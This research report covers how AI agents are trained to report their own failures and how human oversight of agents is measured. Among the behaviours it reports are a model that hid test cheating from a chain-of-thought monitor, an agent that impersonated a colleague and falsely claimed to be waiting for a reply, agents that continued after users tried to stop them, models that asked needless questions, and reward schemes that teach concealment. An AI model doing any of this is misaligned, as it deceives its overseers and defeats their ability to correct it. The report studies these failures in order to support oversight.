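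It is unclear whether training a model to confess makes its confessions more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without special training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in its confessions before or after the training. Marks therefore suspects that the training made the confessions more thorough rather than more honest. OpenAI's researchers accept that this may be true, but point to the weak-judge experiment, in which the model learned to deceive the judge in its answers and still confessed.

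For ordinary mistakes, it hardly matters whether training makes an agent's reports more honest or only more thorough, because the operator gains as much either way. The difference matters a great deal if the agent has a reason to hide something, since training for thoroughness might do nothing in that case. Researchers can check this by testing confessions in cases where the untrained model lies when asked. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* describes another approach, in which agents are trained to raise a flag when they act covertly.

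### Learning from the moments when people step in

Operators produce training data whenever they interrupt an agent. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of this kind, called CowCorpus. Twenty people each did 20 tasks on websites with an agent's help, and the software recorded every time a person took control. People stepped in to correct errors, to add preferences they hadn't mentioned, and to handle pages the agent couldn't. Some took over late and finished the job themselves, some traded control back and forth, some made brief corrections, and some never intervened.

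Guo and colleagues trained models to predict, before each step, whether the user would intervene. They report a 61 to 63 percent improvement in accuracy, meaning percentage points, over untrained versions that were right only 18 to 24 percent of the time. Their best model reached 85.3 percent, but always predicting "no intervention" would also score 85.3 percent, because users let about six steps in seven pass. The published scores imply that the best model predicted 8 of the 37 interventions in the test, as well as 8 that didn't happen.

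Sixteen people who used an agent that paused only when a model predicted an intervention rated it 36.8 percent higher on average than an earlier group had rated the previous version. Only four of the 16 had used both versions, and the study did not measure how many errors were caught.

A deeper problem with learning from interventions is that the data show when people stepped in, not when they should have. If 20 operators overlook an empty archive, the data will contain 20 examples with "no intervention" as the correct prediction, and an agent trained on them will learn to stay quiet. Guo and colleagues had to exclude people who never stepped in, because their runs had nothing to predict, yet these people most need a signal. Developers could add examples from experts who review finished runs, knowing the outcome, and mark where they would have intervened.

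*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) uses interventions to locate a fault inside the model. The agent receives a one-line request, such as shipping the draft addressed to Sam, and sees three items. It may ask which draft the user means even when only one fits. Four of the five models studied asked needless questions on 82 to 93 percent of unambiguous requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so on about 36 percent. These rates don't describe models in general, because the researchers selected small models that asked too much but sometimes acted directly.

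In these runs, a fixed rule that was given the right item stood in for a human operator and marked each needless question as an intervention. Two people checked samples of its verdicts and agreed with nearly all of them. But a human operator can get tired and miss visible failures, which the rule never did.

In the four models that asked most, internal activity correctly showed that a request was clear even as the model asked about it, so better detection of ambiguity would not solve the problem. Zavattari and colleagues adjusted activity at a single layer, which turned 72 to 100 percent of the needless questions into actions, depending on the model. For one model, they then built a version that adjusted activity only when the request looked clear and a question was coming. In three trials of 200 requests, failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. An instruction not to ask unnecessary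 questions, by contrast, increased the number of interventions in all three trials.

### How a rewarded signal can teach concealment

Zavattari and colleagues also measured the burden on a simulated overseer who watched only some of the runs. Their measure counted the runs watched and the interventions made, but not failures in unwatched runs. They used it only for evaluation, which is fortunate because an agent trained to reduce this burden could do so by failing only in unwatched runs.

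The objective with rescues and false stops has a similar weakness. If the trainer knows that a run failed, the agent gains nothing by hiding the failure, because R subtracts points for the harm anyway. But suppose the trainer checks only that the old records have left the live database. The archive agent's bad run then counts as a finished job worth 10 points. If the agent mentions its doubt and the operator stops it, the trainer records a false stop, and the run scores zero minus the penalty for two minutes of the operator's attention. Over many runs, this would teach the agent to keep quiet about the failures that the trainer can't see.

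The clearest experimental evidence comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). While training a model on programming tasks, OpenAI had a second model monitor the first one's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The first model often wrote that it intended to cheat on the tests. OpenAI then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged such reasoning. The first model cheated less after that, but the monitor could detect almost none of the cheating that remained.

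In one run without the penalty, the model wrote that it would make the software skip all the tests, then did so. In a run with the penalty, it discussed possible bugs at length, then replaced a test with one that always passes. The monitor saw only the reasoning, so a monitor that also read the code might have caught the change. OpenAI nevertheless advised developers not to put strong pressure on a model's reasoning until researchers understand the effects better.

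The same thing could happen to a display, a plan preview or a stated doubt. Mitchell and colleagues warned that training on operators' approvals could favor plans that are easy to skim. An agent may learn to write such plans before it learns to do better work, because it only has to replace "delete 13,000 records" with "clear out inactive records".

### Keeping the reward for honesty separate

One approach is to never penalize the agent for showing trouble. Confessions do this by rewarding the report separately from the task, but the same network still learns from both rewards. *Split Personality Training* (2026) goes further by training a small add-on to the model to report honestly. Developers switch the add-on off while the model does its main task, so training the add-on can't change how the model does that task.

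Separate rewards protect the honesty of confessions only during training. If a company keeps choosing to release the model that confesses least, it brings back the pressure to hide problems.

A different approach rewards reasoning for being informative, without relying on a monitor's judgment. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) have the model produce several solutions to each task, each with its own reasoning. They reward each piece of reasoning according to how much more probable it makes the solution that followed it than the other pieces of reasoning do. Reasoning that would fit any of the solutions equally well gets no reward. They also discourage the model from changing which solutions follow from given reasoning, so that it can't easily use ordinary words as a private code.

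They began with a small model that earlier training had taught to cheat and to hide it from a monitor.

| | Tasks cheated on | Tasks solved properly | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the constraint, undetected cheating fell from about 85 percent of tasks to about 17 percent. This is good evidence that training can undo concealment as well as cause it. But the monitor, a program that could read every line, still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheating. Reasoning that gives a program more information may also be too long for a person with only a minute to read it.

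### Scoring stated confidence

If an agent states how likely it is to succeed, developers can choose a reward that makes the honest number the best one to give. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose an agent has a 70 percent chance of being right.

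| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | **0.49** |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |

An agent that overstates or understates its confidence lowers its average reward. One that tries to game the rule by failing on purpose and correctly predicting the failure earns zero. When an agent reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is the square of its chance of success, so better work always raises the average reward.

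Some other proper scoring rules lack this protection. If the reward used the logarithm of the stated probability instead, an honest attempt with a 50 percent chance of being correct would average 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn a higher reward, 0.

On the kind of question used in training, Damani and colleagues cut the calibration error to 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for ordinary training, with almost the same accuracy. On new kinds of question the error was 21 points, compared with 46, so an operator shouldn't assume calibration will be as good on unfamiliar work.

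These experiments used questions whose answers don't depend on what the model says, but a warning to an operator is supposed to change what happens. Suppose the archive agent honestly reports a 10 percent chance of succeeding without help. The operator clarifies the instruction, and the run succeeds. The rule then subtracts 0.81 for a poor forecast. If operators step in at anything under 50 percent, the agent could have said 49 percent, received the same help and lost only 0.26, so it would learn to tone down its most serious warnings.

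*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows more generally that when forecasts influence events, a proper scoring rule can reward a forecaster for manipulating the outcome. A natural fix is to ask the agent for the chance of success if nobody steps in, and to score that forecast only on runs where nobody did. But if operators step in after every serious warning, the developer never finds out whether those warnings were right. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites an earlier proof that such forecasts can be accurate if the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random among all the available actions. Operators would then have to ignore a serious warning occasionally.

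A developer can often test whether a warning was justified by copying the run into an isolated test environment at the moment of the warning and letting the copy continue without help. Meanwhile, the operator can intervene in the real run, since no sensible operator would let an agent continue without help on a live customer database just to test its warning.

### Testing on operators and failures the agent hasn't met

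A developer can't tell from the number of warnings whether training has reduced trouble or hidden it. Here are invented results for 1,000 runs before and after training.

| | Failures | Failures with a warning | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| After training | 50 | 5 | 45 |

The agent now fails half as often, but more of its failures reach the customer unnoticed. Operators would see warnings of real trouble drop from 60 to 5 and conclude that the agent had improved enormously. To detect the unnoticed failures, the developer needs to know the true number of failures, which usually means planting faults or checking a sample of runs thoroughly.

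The test should use different planted faults from the ones in training, because an agent that has learned to report failing tests may still say nothing about a misread instruction. It should also use new operators, because an agent trained with the same ten people may learn which phrases reassure them.

Tests should also include cases where the opposite behavior is right. Zavattari and colleagues retrained part of one model, gemma-2-2b, to stop asking needless questions. It then acted directly on all 100 clear requests, which would have been a perfect score if the test had included only clear requests. But it also acted directly on all 100 ambiguous requests, when it should have asked for clarification.

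Even a good test becomes less reliable with repeated use. A developer who retrains the agent after each failure and releases the first version that passes is selecting for agents that pass that test, and some will do so by hiding trouble in a way the test doesn't cover. The developer can limit this by reserving one set of operators and faults for the final decision, provided they don't go back to training and use the same set again.

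## How to measure whether operators notice in time

To find out whether a display, an alarm or a pause helps, a team has to plant failures that start at known times and observe how operators respond. The procedure below combines methods from experiments in several fields.

### Planting the failures

Planted failures should resemble the ones agents really produce. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically entered 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap before the visible symptom was 67 percent of the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. Claude labeled the runs and was highly confident in fewer than half of its labels, so the figures are rough. Still, they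 suggest planting most errors early, leaving one or two clues in the record, and having the obvious symptom appear late or not at all.

Wang and colleagues describe a run that would be a good basis for a test. An agent needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An operator who glanced at the log would have seen an agent waiting for a colleague, which looks normal.

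The team should include several kinds of silent failure, such as a misread instruction, a wrong destination and an invented fact. A few failures that produce an error message are useful too, because an operator who misses those probably isn't looking at all.

For each failure, the team records when it starts and when the harm becomes permanent. This is much easier with planted failures than with natural ones, where labelers can disagree about the start. The runs that Wang and colleagues studied included 88 in which people had already marked the decisive mistake. New labels put the origin earlier in 37 of those.

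Some planted failures should leave operators little or no time to step in, as real ones often do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents between people and agents, and in 54 of the 60 incidents in one category, users got control back only after consequential actions had begun or finished. The team should include planted failures like these in the total, because the lack of time is a design fault, but should also report results for just the failures that someone could have stopped.

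Failures in the test also have to be rare, or people will start looking for them. One failing run in 50 is a practical rate, though a good agent would fail far less often. An operator who supervises 20 runs an hour would encounter one failure in a two-and-a-half-hour session.

A long test session gives attention time to fade. Mackworth's volunteers got worse at spotting signals after half an hour, so the failure should occur at a random time after that. A second group could face the failure in the first ten minutes, to show how much of the problem comes from fading attention and how much was there from the start. Both groups need other work that matters to them, because people in earlier research who only had gauges to watch caught nearly every failure.

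Operators shouldn't know when a failure is coming, or that the test is about noticing failures. They can agree to take part in a study of how people work with agents and learn its full purpose afterward. Once they have caught one failure, they will expect others, so the team should report results for the first failure each operator faces separately from later ones. The test runs in a copy of the real system, so a missed failure doesn't damage the real one.

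### Timing each step

Here is the record for the archive agent and the attentive operator from the first example.

| Event | Seconds into the run | How the team knows |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 72 | The team planted the error |
| First signal | 120 | The software logs when the record counts appear |
| Noticing | 165 | The operator looks at the counts, then opens the archive |
| Diagnosis | 205 | The operator explains the problem |
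| Action | 220 | The software logs the stop |
| Permanent harm | 240 | The team set this in advance |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates whether information is available from whether people detect it and how they interpret it. The times in the table make roughly the same distinctions. A long gap between onset and first signal means the agent or its display is at fault. If the signal appears promptly but nobody looks, the team should make it harder to miss. If people look but take minutes to understand it, the team should add more explanation to the signal.

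The moment an operator notices a problem is the hardest event to time. An eye tracker records where people look, but someone can look straight at a suspicious zero without realizing that anything is wrong. A button marked "something seems odd" would give a more precise time, but it would also remind people to look for oddities. The best evidence is often the first thing an operator does differently, such as opening the archive or asking the agent a question.

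To measure diagnosis, the team has to ask people, right after they stop a run, what they thought was wrong. Someone who stops the archive agent because it seems slow has saved the records by luck. The team should also ask what drew their attention. In the aquarium task, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that only two participants noticed the agent's assumption that the family lived outside Washington State. The system had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment, so only the first catch is evidence that the design helped.

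An agent may keep acting after the operator presses stop, so the log should show when the agent's last action took effect as well as when the operator pressed the button. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* covers 42 incidents in which intervention failed. In 25, the agent continued or escalated after the user pushed back, and in 17, it carried on despite attempts to interrupt it.

### The measures

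| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Share stopped in time | failures stopped before permanent harm ÷ all planted failures |
| Delay | time of action − time of onset |
| Lead time left | time of permanent harm − time of action |
| False stops per hour | good runs stopped ÷ hours of supervision |
| Sensitivity | d′ = z(H) − z(F) |
| Willingness to stop | c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] |
| Attention per rescue | minutes spent on signals and checks ÷ failures stopped in time |

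H is the share of failing runs that operators stopped, including those they stopped too late, and F is the share of good runs that they stopped. The archive operator's delay is 148 seconds, which leaves 20 seconds of lead time. A negative lead time means the stop came after the harm.

The measure c is the operator's threshold for stopping a run, so it falls as operators become readier to stop one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends separating it from sensitivity because the way an AI system presents its advice can shift how much evidence people demand, and an overall score can hide that shift. If operators stop no good runs, z(F) is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count of stops and 1 to each total number of runs.

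### Failures that nobody noticed

Averaging the delay over only the failures that operators stopped makes a bad design look fast. Suppose a team tests two displays with ten failures each, and the harm always becomes permanent 168 seconds after onset.

| Display | Delays in seconds | Never stopped | Average delay when stopped | Average with the rest counted as 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 6 | 75.0 | 130.8 |
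| Log and record counts | 60, 70, 80, 90, 110, 120, 140, 150 | 2 | 102.5 | 115.6 |

The log alone seems faster in the fourth column only because that column leaves out its harder failures. The last column gives the restricted mean, which counts an unnoticed failure as lasting the full 168 seconds, since we know only that the operator would have needed at least that long. Medians also work. With the counts, operators stopped half of the failures within 110 seconds, while the median for the log alone is known only to be more than 168 seconds.

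When some failures leave operators more time to act than others, the team can use the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times. It tracks the share of failures not yet stopped, starting at 100 percent. If an operator stops one of ten open failures, the share falls to 9/10. If two more then reach permanent harm, they leave the count without changing the share. When an operator stops one of the remaining seven, the share becomes 9/10 × 6/7, or 77 percent.

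### When more detections make a design worse

In a larger hypothetical test, operators supervise 5,000 runs with each of two designs, over 250 hours. The first design is a good display, and the second adds a sensitive alarm.

| | Display | Display and alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped, of 100 | 60 | 75 |
| Failing runs stopped in time, of 100 | 50 | 65 |
| Good runs stopped, of 4,900 | 49 | 490 |
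| False stops per hour | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Willingness to stop (c) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Attention per rescue | 36 minutes | 72 minutes |

The alarm led to more rescues because operators stopped more runs of both kinds, good and bad. But d′ fell, which means they became worse at telling the two apart.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the base rate. Suppose a failure that nobody stops in time takes 20 hours to repair, and a false stop wastes half an hour. The next table adds these losses to the time operators spent on signals and checks, which was 30 hours with the display and 78 with the alarm.

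| Hours lost in 5,000 runs | Display | Display and alarm |
|---|---|---|
| In the test, with 100 failures | 1,055 | **1,023** |
| In ordinary work, with 10 failures | **155** | 398 |

The alarm gives slightly better results in the test but much worse results in ordinary work, where it prevents only one or two more losses and stops about 450 more good runs. With these figures, it is worth using only if more than about one run in 56 fails. A team that plants failures at an unrealistic rate therefore has to recalculate its results for the real rate. Even then, the team is assuming that operators would behave the same way if failures were rarer, when they would probably catch a smaller share of them.

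### How many failures a test needs

Suppose one design lets operators stop 40 percent of failures in time and another lets them stop 60 percent. The number of planted failures needed for each design is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and p is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. Here the formula gives (1.386 + 0.582)² ÷ 0.04, or about 97 failures per design.

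At one failure in 50 runs, 97 failures take 4,850 runs, or 97 people working for two and a half hours each. Showing each person one failure is better than showing fewer people several, partly because nobody has been put on guard by an earlier failure. People also differ in how careful they are, so five failures shown to one person provide less information than five shown to different people. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of failures per person and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between results from the same person. With five failures each and a correlation of 0.2, the test needs about 175 failures, which means 35 people. At the same failure rate, each of them would have to work for twelve and a half hours, so the total rises from about 240 hours to nearly 440.

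### Freezing the work to ask questions

Counting the failures that operators caught in time doesn't explain why they missed the others. Endsley developed a test to help explain this, called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays and asks the operator what is going on. Because the simulation records the true state, the experimenter can mark each answer right or wrong.

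Frozen at step 20, the archive run could produce these questions.

| What the question tests | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many records are in the archive? | None |
| Comprehension | Where are the 3,500 records that the agent removed? | Only in the recycle bin |
| Projection | What will be recoverable once the agent finishes? | None of the removed records |

An operator who answers only the first question correctly has read the display without understanding it. The questions should also cover things that are going well, and the team should also freeze runs that are going well, or operators will learn that a freeze means trouble. Asking about the archive also reveals the problem, so the team should end that run after the questions and measure rescues in other runs.

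The method seems to detect real differences. In a 2021 review, Endsley found that it detected the expected difference between conditions in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 that used it as intended. Another method, which asks questions while the work continues, did so in 64 percent. Endsley has an interest in the first method, but *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, also finds that question-based tests have the best supporting evidence. People's ratings of their own awareness mostly don't match their answers to the questions.

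Better awareness doesn't guarantee more rescues, though. Yuan, Zhao and Jia (2026) combined 87 studies in *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* and found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. In an earlier meta-analysis of 678 results from 77 papers, Bakdash and colleagues (2021) found an average correlation of 0.26, which accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in performance. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. They concluded that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. The operator in the archive example could answer all three questions correctly and still be unable to find the stop control. Freeze tests are good for working out why a design fails, but they can't replace counting rescues.

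### Workload, confidence and trust

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. *MUSE* (2026) used it with people supervising a data analysis agent. These ratings help when two designs lead to the same number of rescues, because the more tiring one may do worse over a whole day. A low workload rating is ambiguous on its own, since an operator who has stopped checking also has little work to do.

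Confidence and trust ratings are worse substitutes. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish how well people think they are overseeing an agent, what they do to oversee it, and whether they catch the defect. Their participants stayed confident even when they missed one. Satisfaction ratings from third parties don't solve the problem either. *GAUGE* (2026) found that scores from AI judges and a three-person panel were unrelated to an objective measure of whether agents had completed their tasks.

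Operators' confidence in each run is still worth recording. If they are much less sure about failing runs than good ones, they have noticed something without acting on it, and an easier way to pause the agent might be enough. Trust ratings may help predict whether people will keep using a tool, but a team that chose its display by those ratings could easily pick the one that makes failures hardest to see.

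### Can a language model play the operator?

Replacing the 97 people with a language model would save a lot of money. The closest comparison comes from a tutoring study, *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), in which people and language models watched a simulated student reason through brain teasers. The reasoning appeared 50 characters at a time, and the watcher could step in once.

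| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Average point of stepping in | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Stepped in when the student would have been right | 37% | 72% |

The published rates imply that people stepped in on about 83 percent of the problems the student would have got wrong, and the models on nearly all of them. So a team that used these models in place of human operators would overestimate rescues and false stops, and would greatly overestimate lead time. Telling the models to step in only if truly necessary made little difference.

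Tutoring differs from supervision in that a tutor may reasonably interrupt a student who is doing fine, as people sometimes did to offer praise. But the experiment probably understates the gap for agent operators. The 25 people who watched the reasoning unfold had nothing else to do, and the software asked the models for a decision after every increment. A simulated operator that has to respond to every update can't be answering email when the archive count appears, so the simulation leaves out inattention, which is a large part of what the test is meant to measure.

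Models that play customers err in the other direction, so no fixed correction would work in both settings. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users pushed back less often than people did when things went wrong, and often rated the agent more favorably. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could shift by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

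There is also little evidence that simulated operators can rank designs correctly when their absolute numbers are wrong. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared open models with published data on how often people rely on an AI system's answers. The closest of the larger models was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have been off by only 4.6. These models were fairly small by late 2026 standards. Stronger ones may do better, but a team would first have to show that with human data.

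Before testing a display with people, the team can give a strong model everything on it and check whether the model can tell that the run is failing. If it can't, the display probably lacks the necessary information, and the team should fix it before paying anyone to look at it. If the model does find the problem, the team has learned only that the information is there.

### What European law will require

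Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to monitor the system properly, with the aim of "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" (European Commission, *Article 14*), override its output, and halt it in a safe state. The system's provider must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

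The article covers much of the process from detecting a problem to intervening, but it doesn't specify what share of failures operators must catch or how early, and it requires no test. The measures should also be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Two companies could therefore give very different evidence that their operators can detect anomalies. For example, a company could cite a dashboard and a stop button, although neither shows that an operator would notice an empty archive.

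As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed it for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Such systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so an agent that archives customer records would probably fall outside the rule. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the rules apply from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Technical standards could eventually define effective oversight, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

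A non-binding 2025 guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, comes closer to a real test. It suggests building in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs, for use only in test environments. In its example, a system that manages an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. The guide doesn't specify how rare the errors should be or whether the doctor should know they are coming. Both matter because a doctor who expects a wrong dose will check more carefully than one who has approved 400 good ones in a row.
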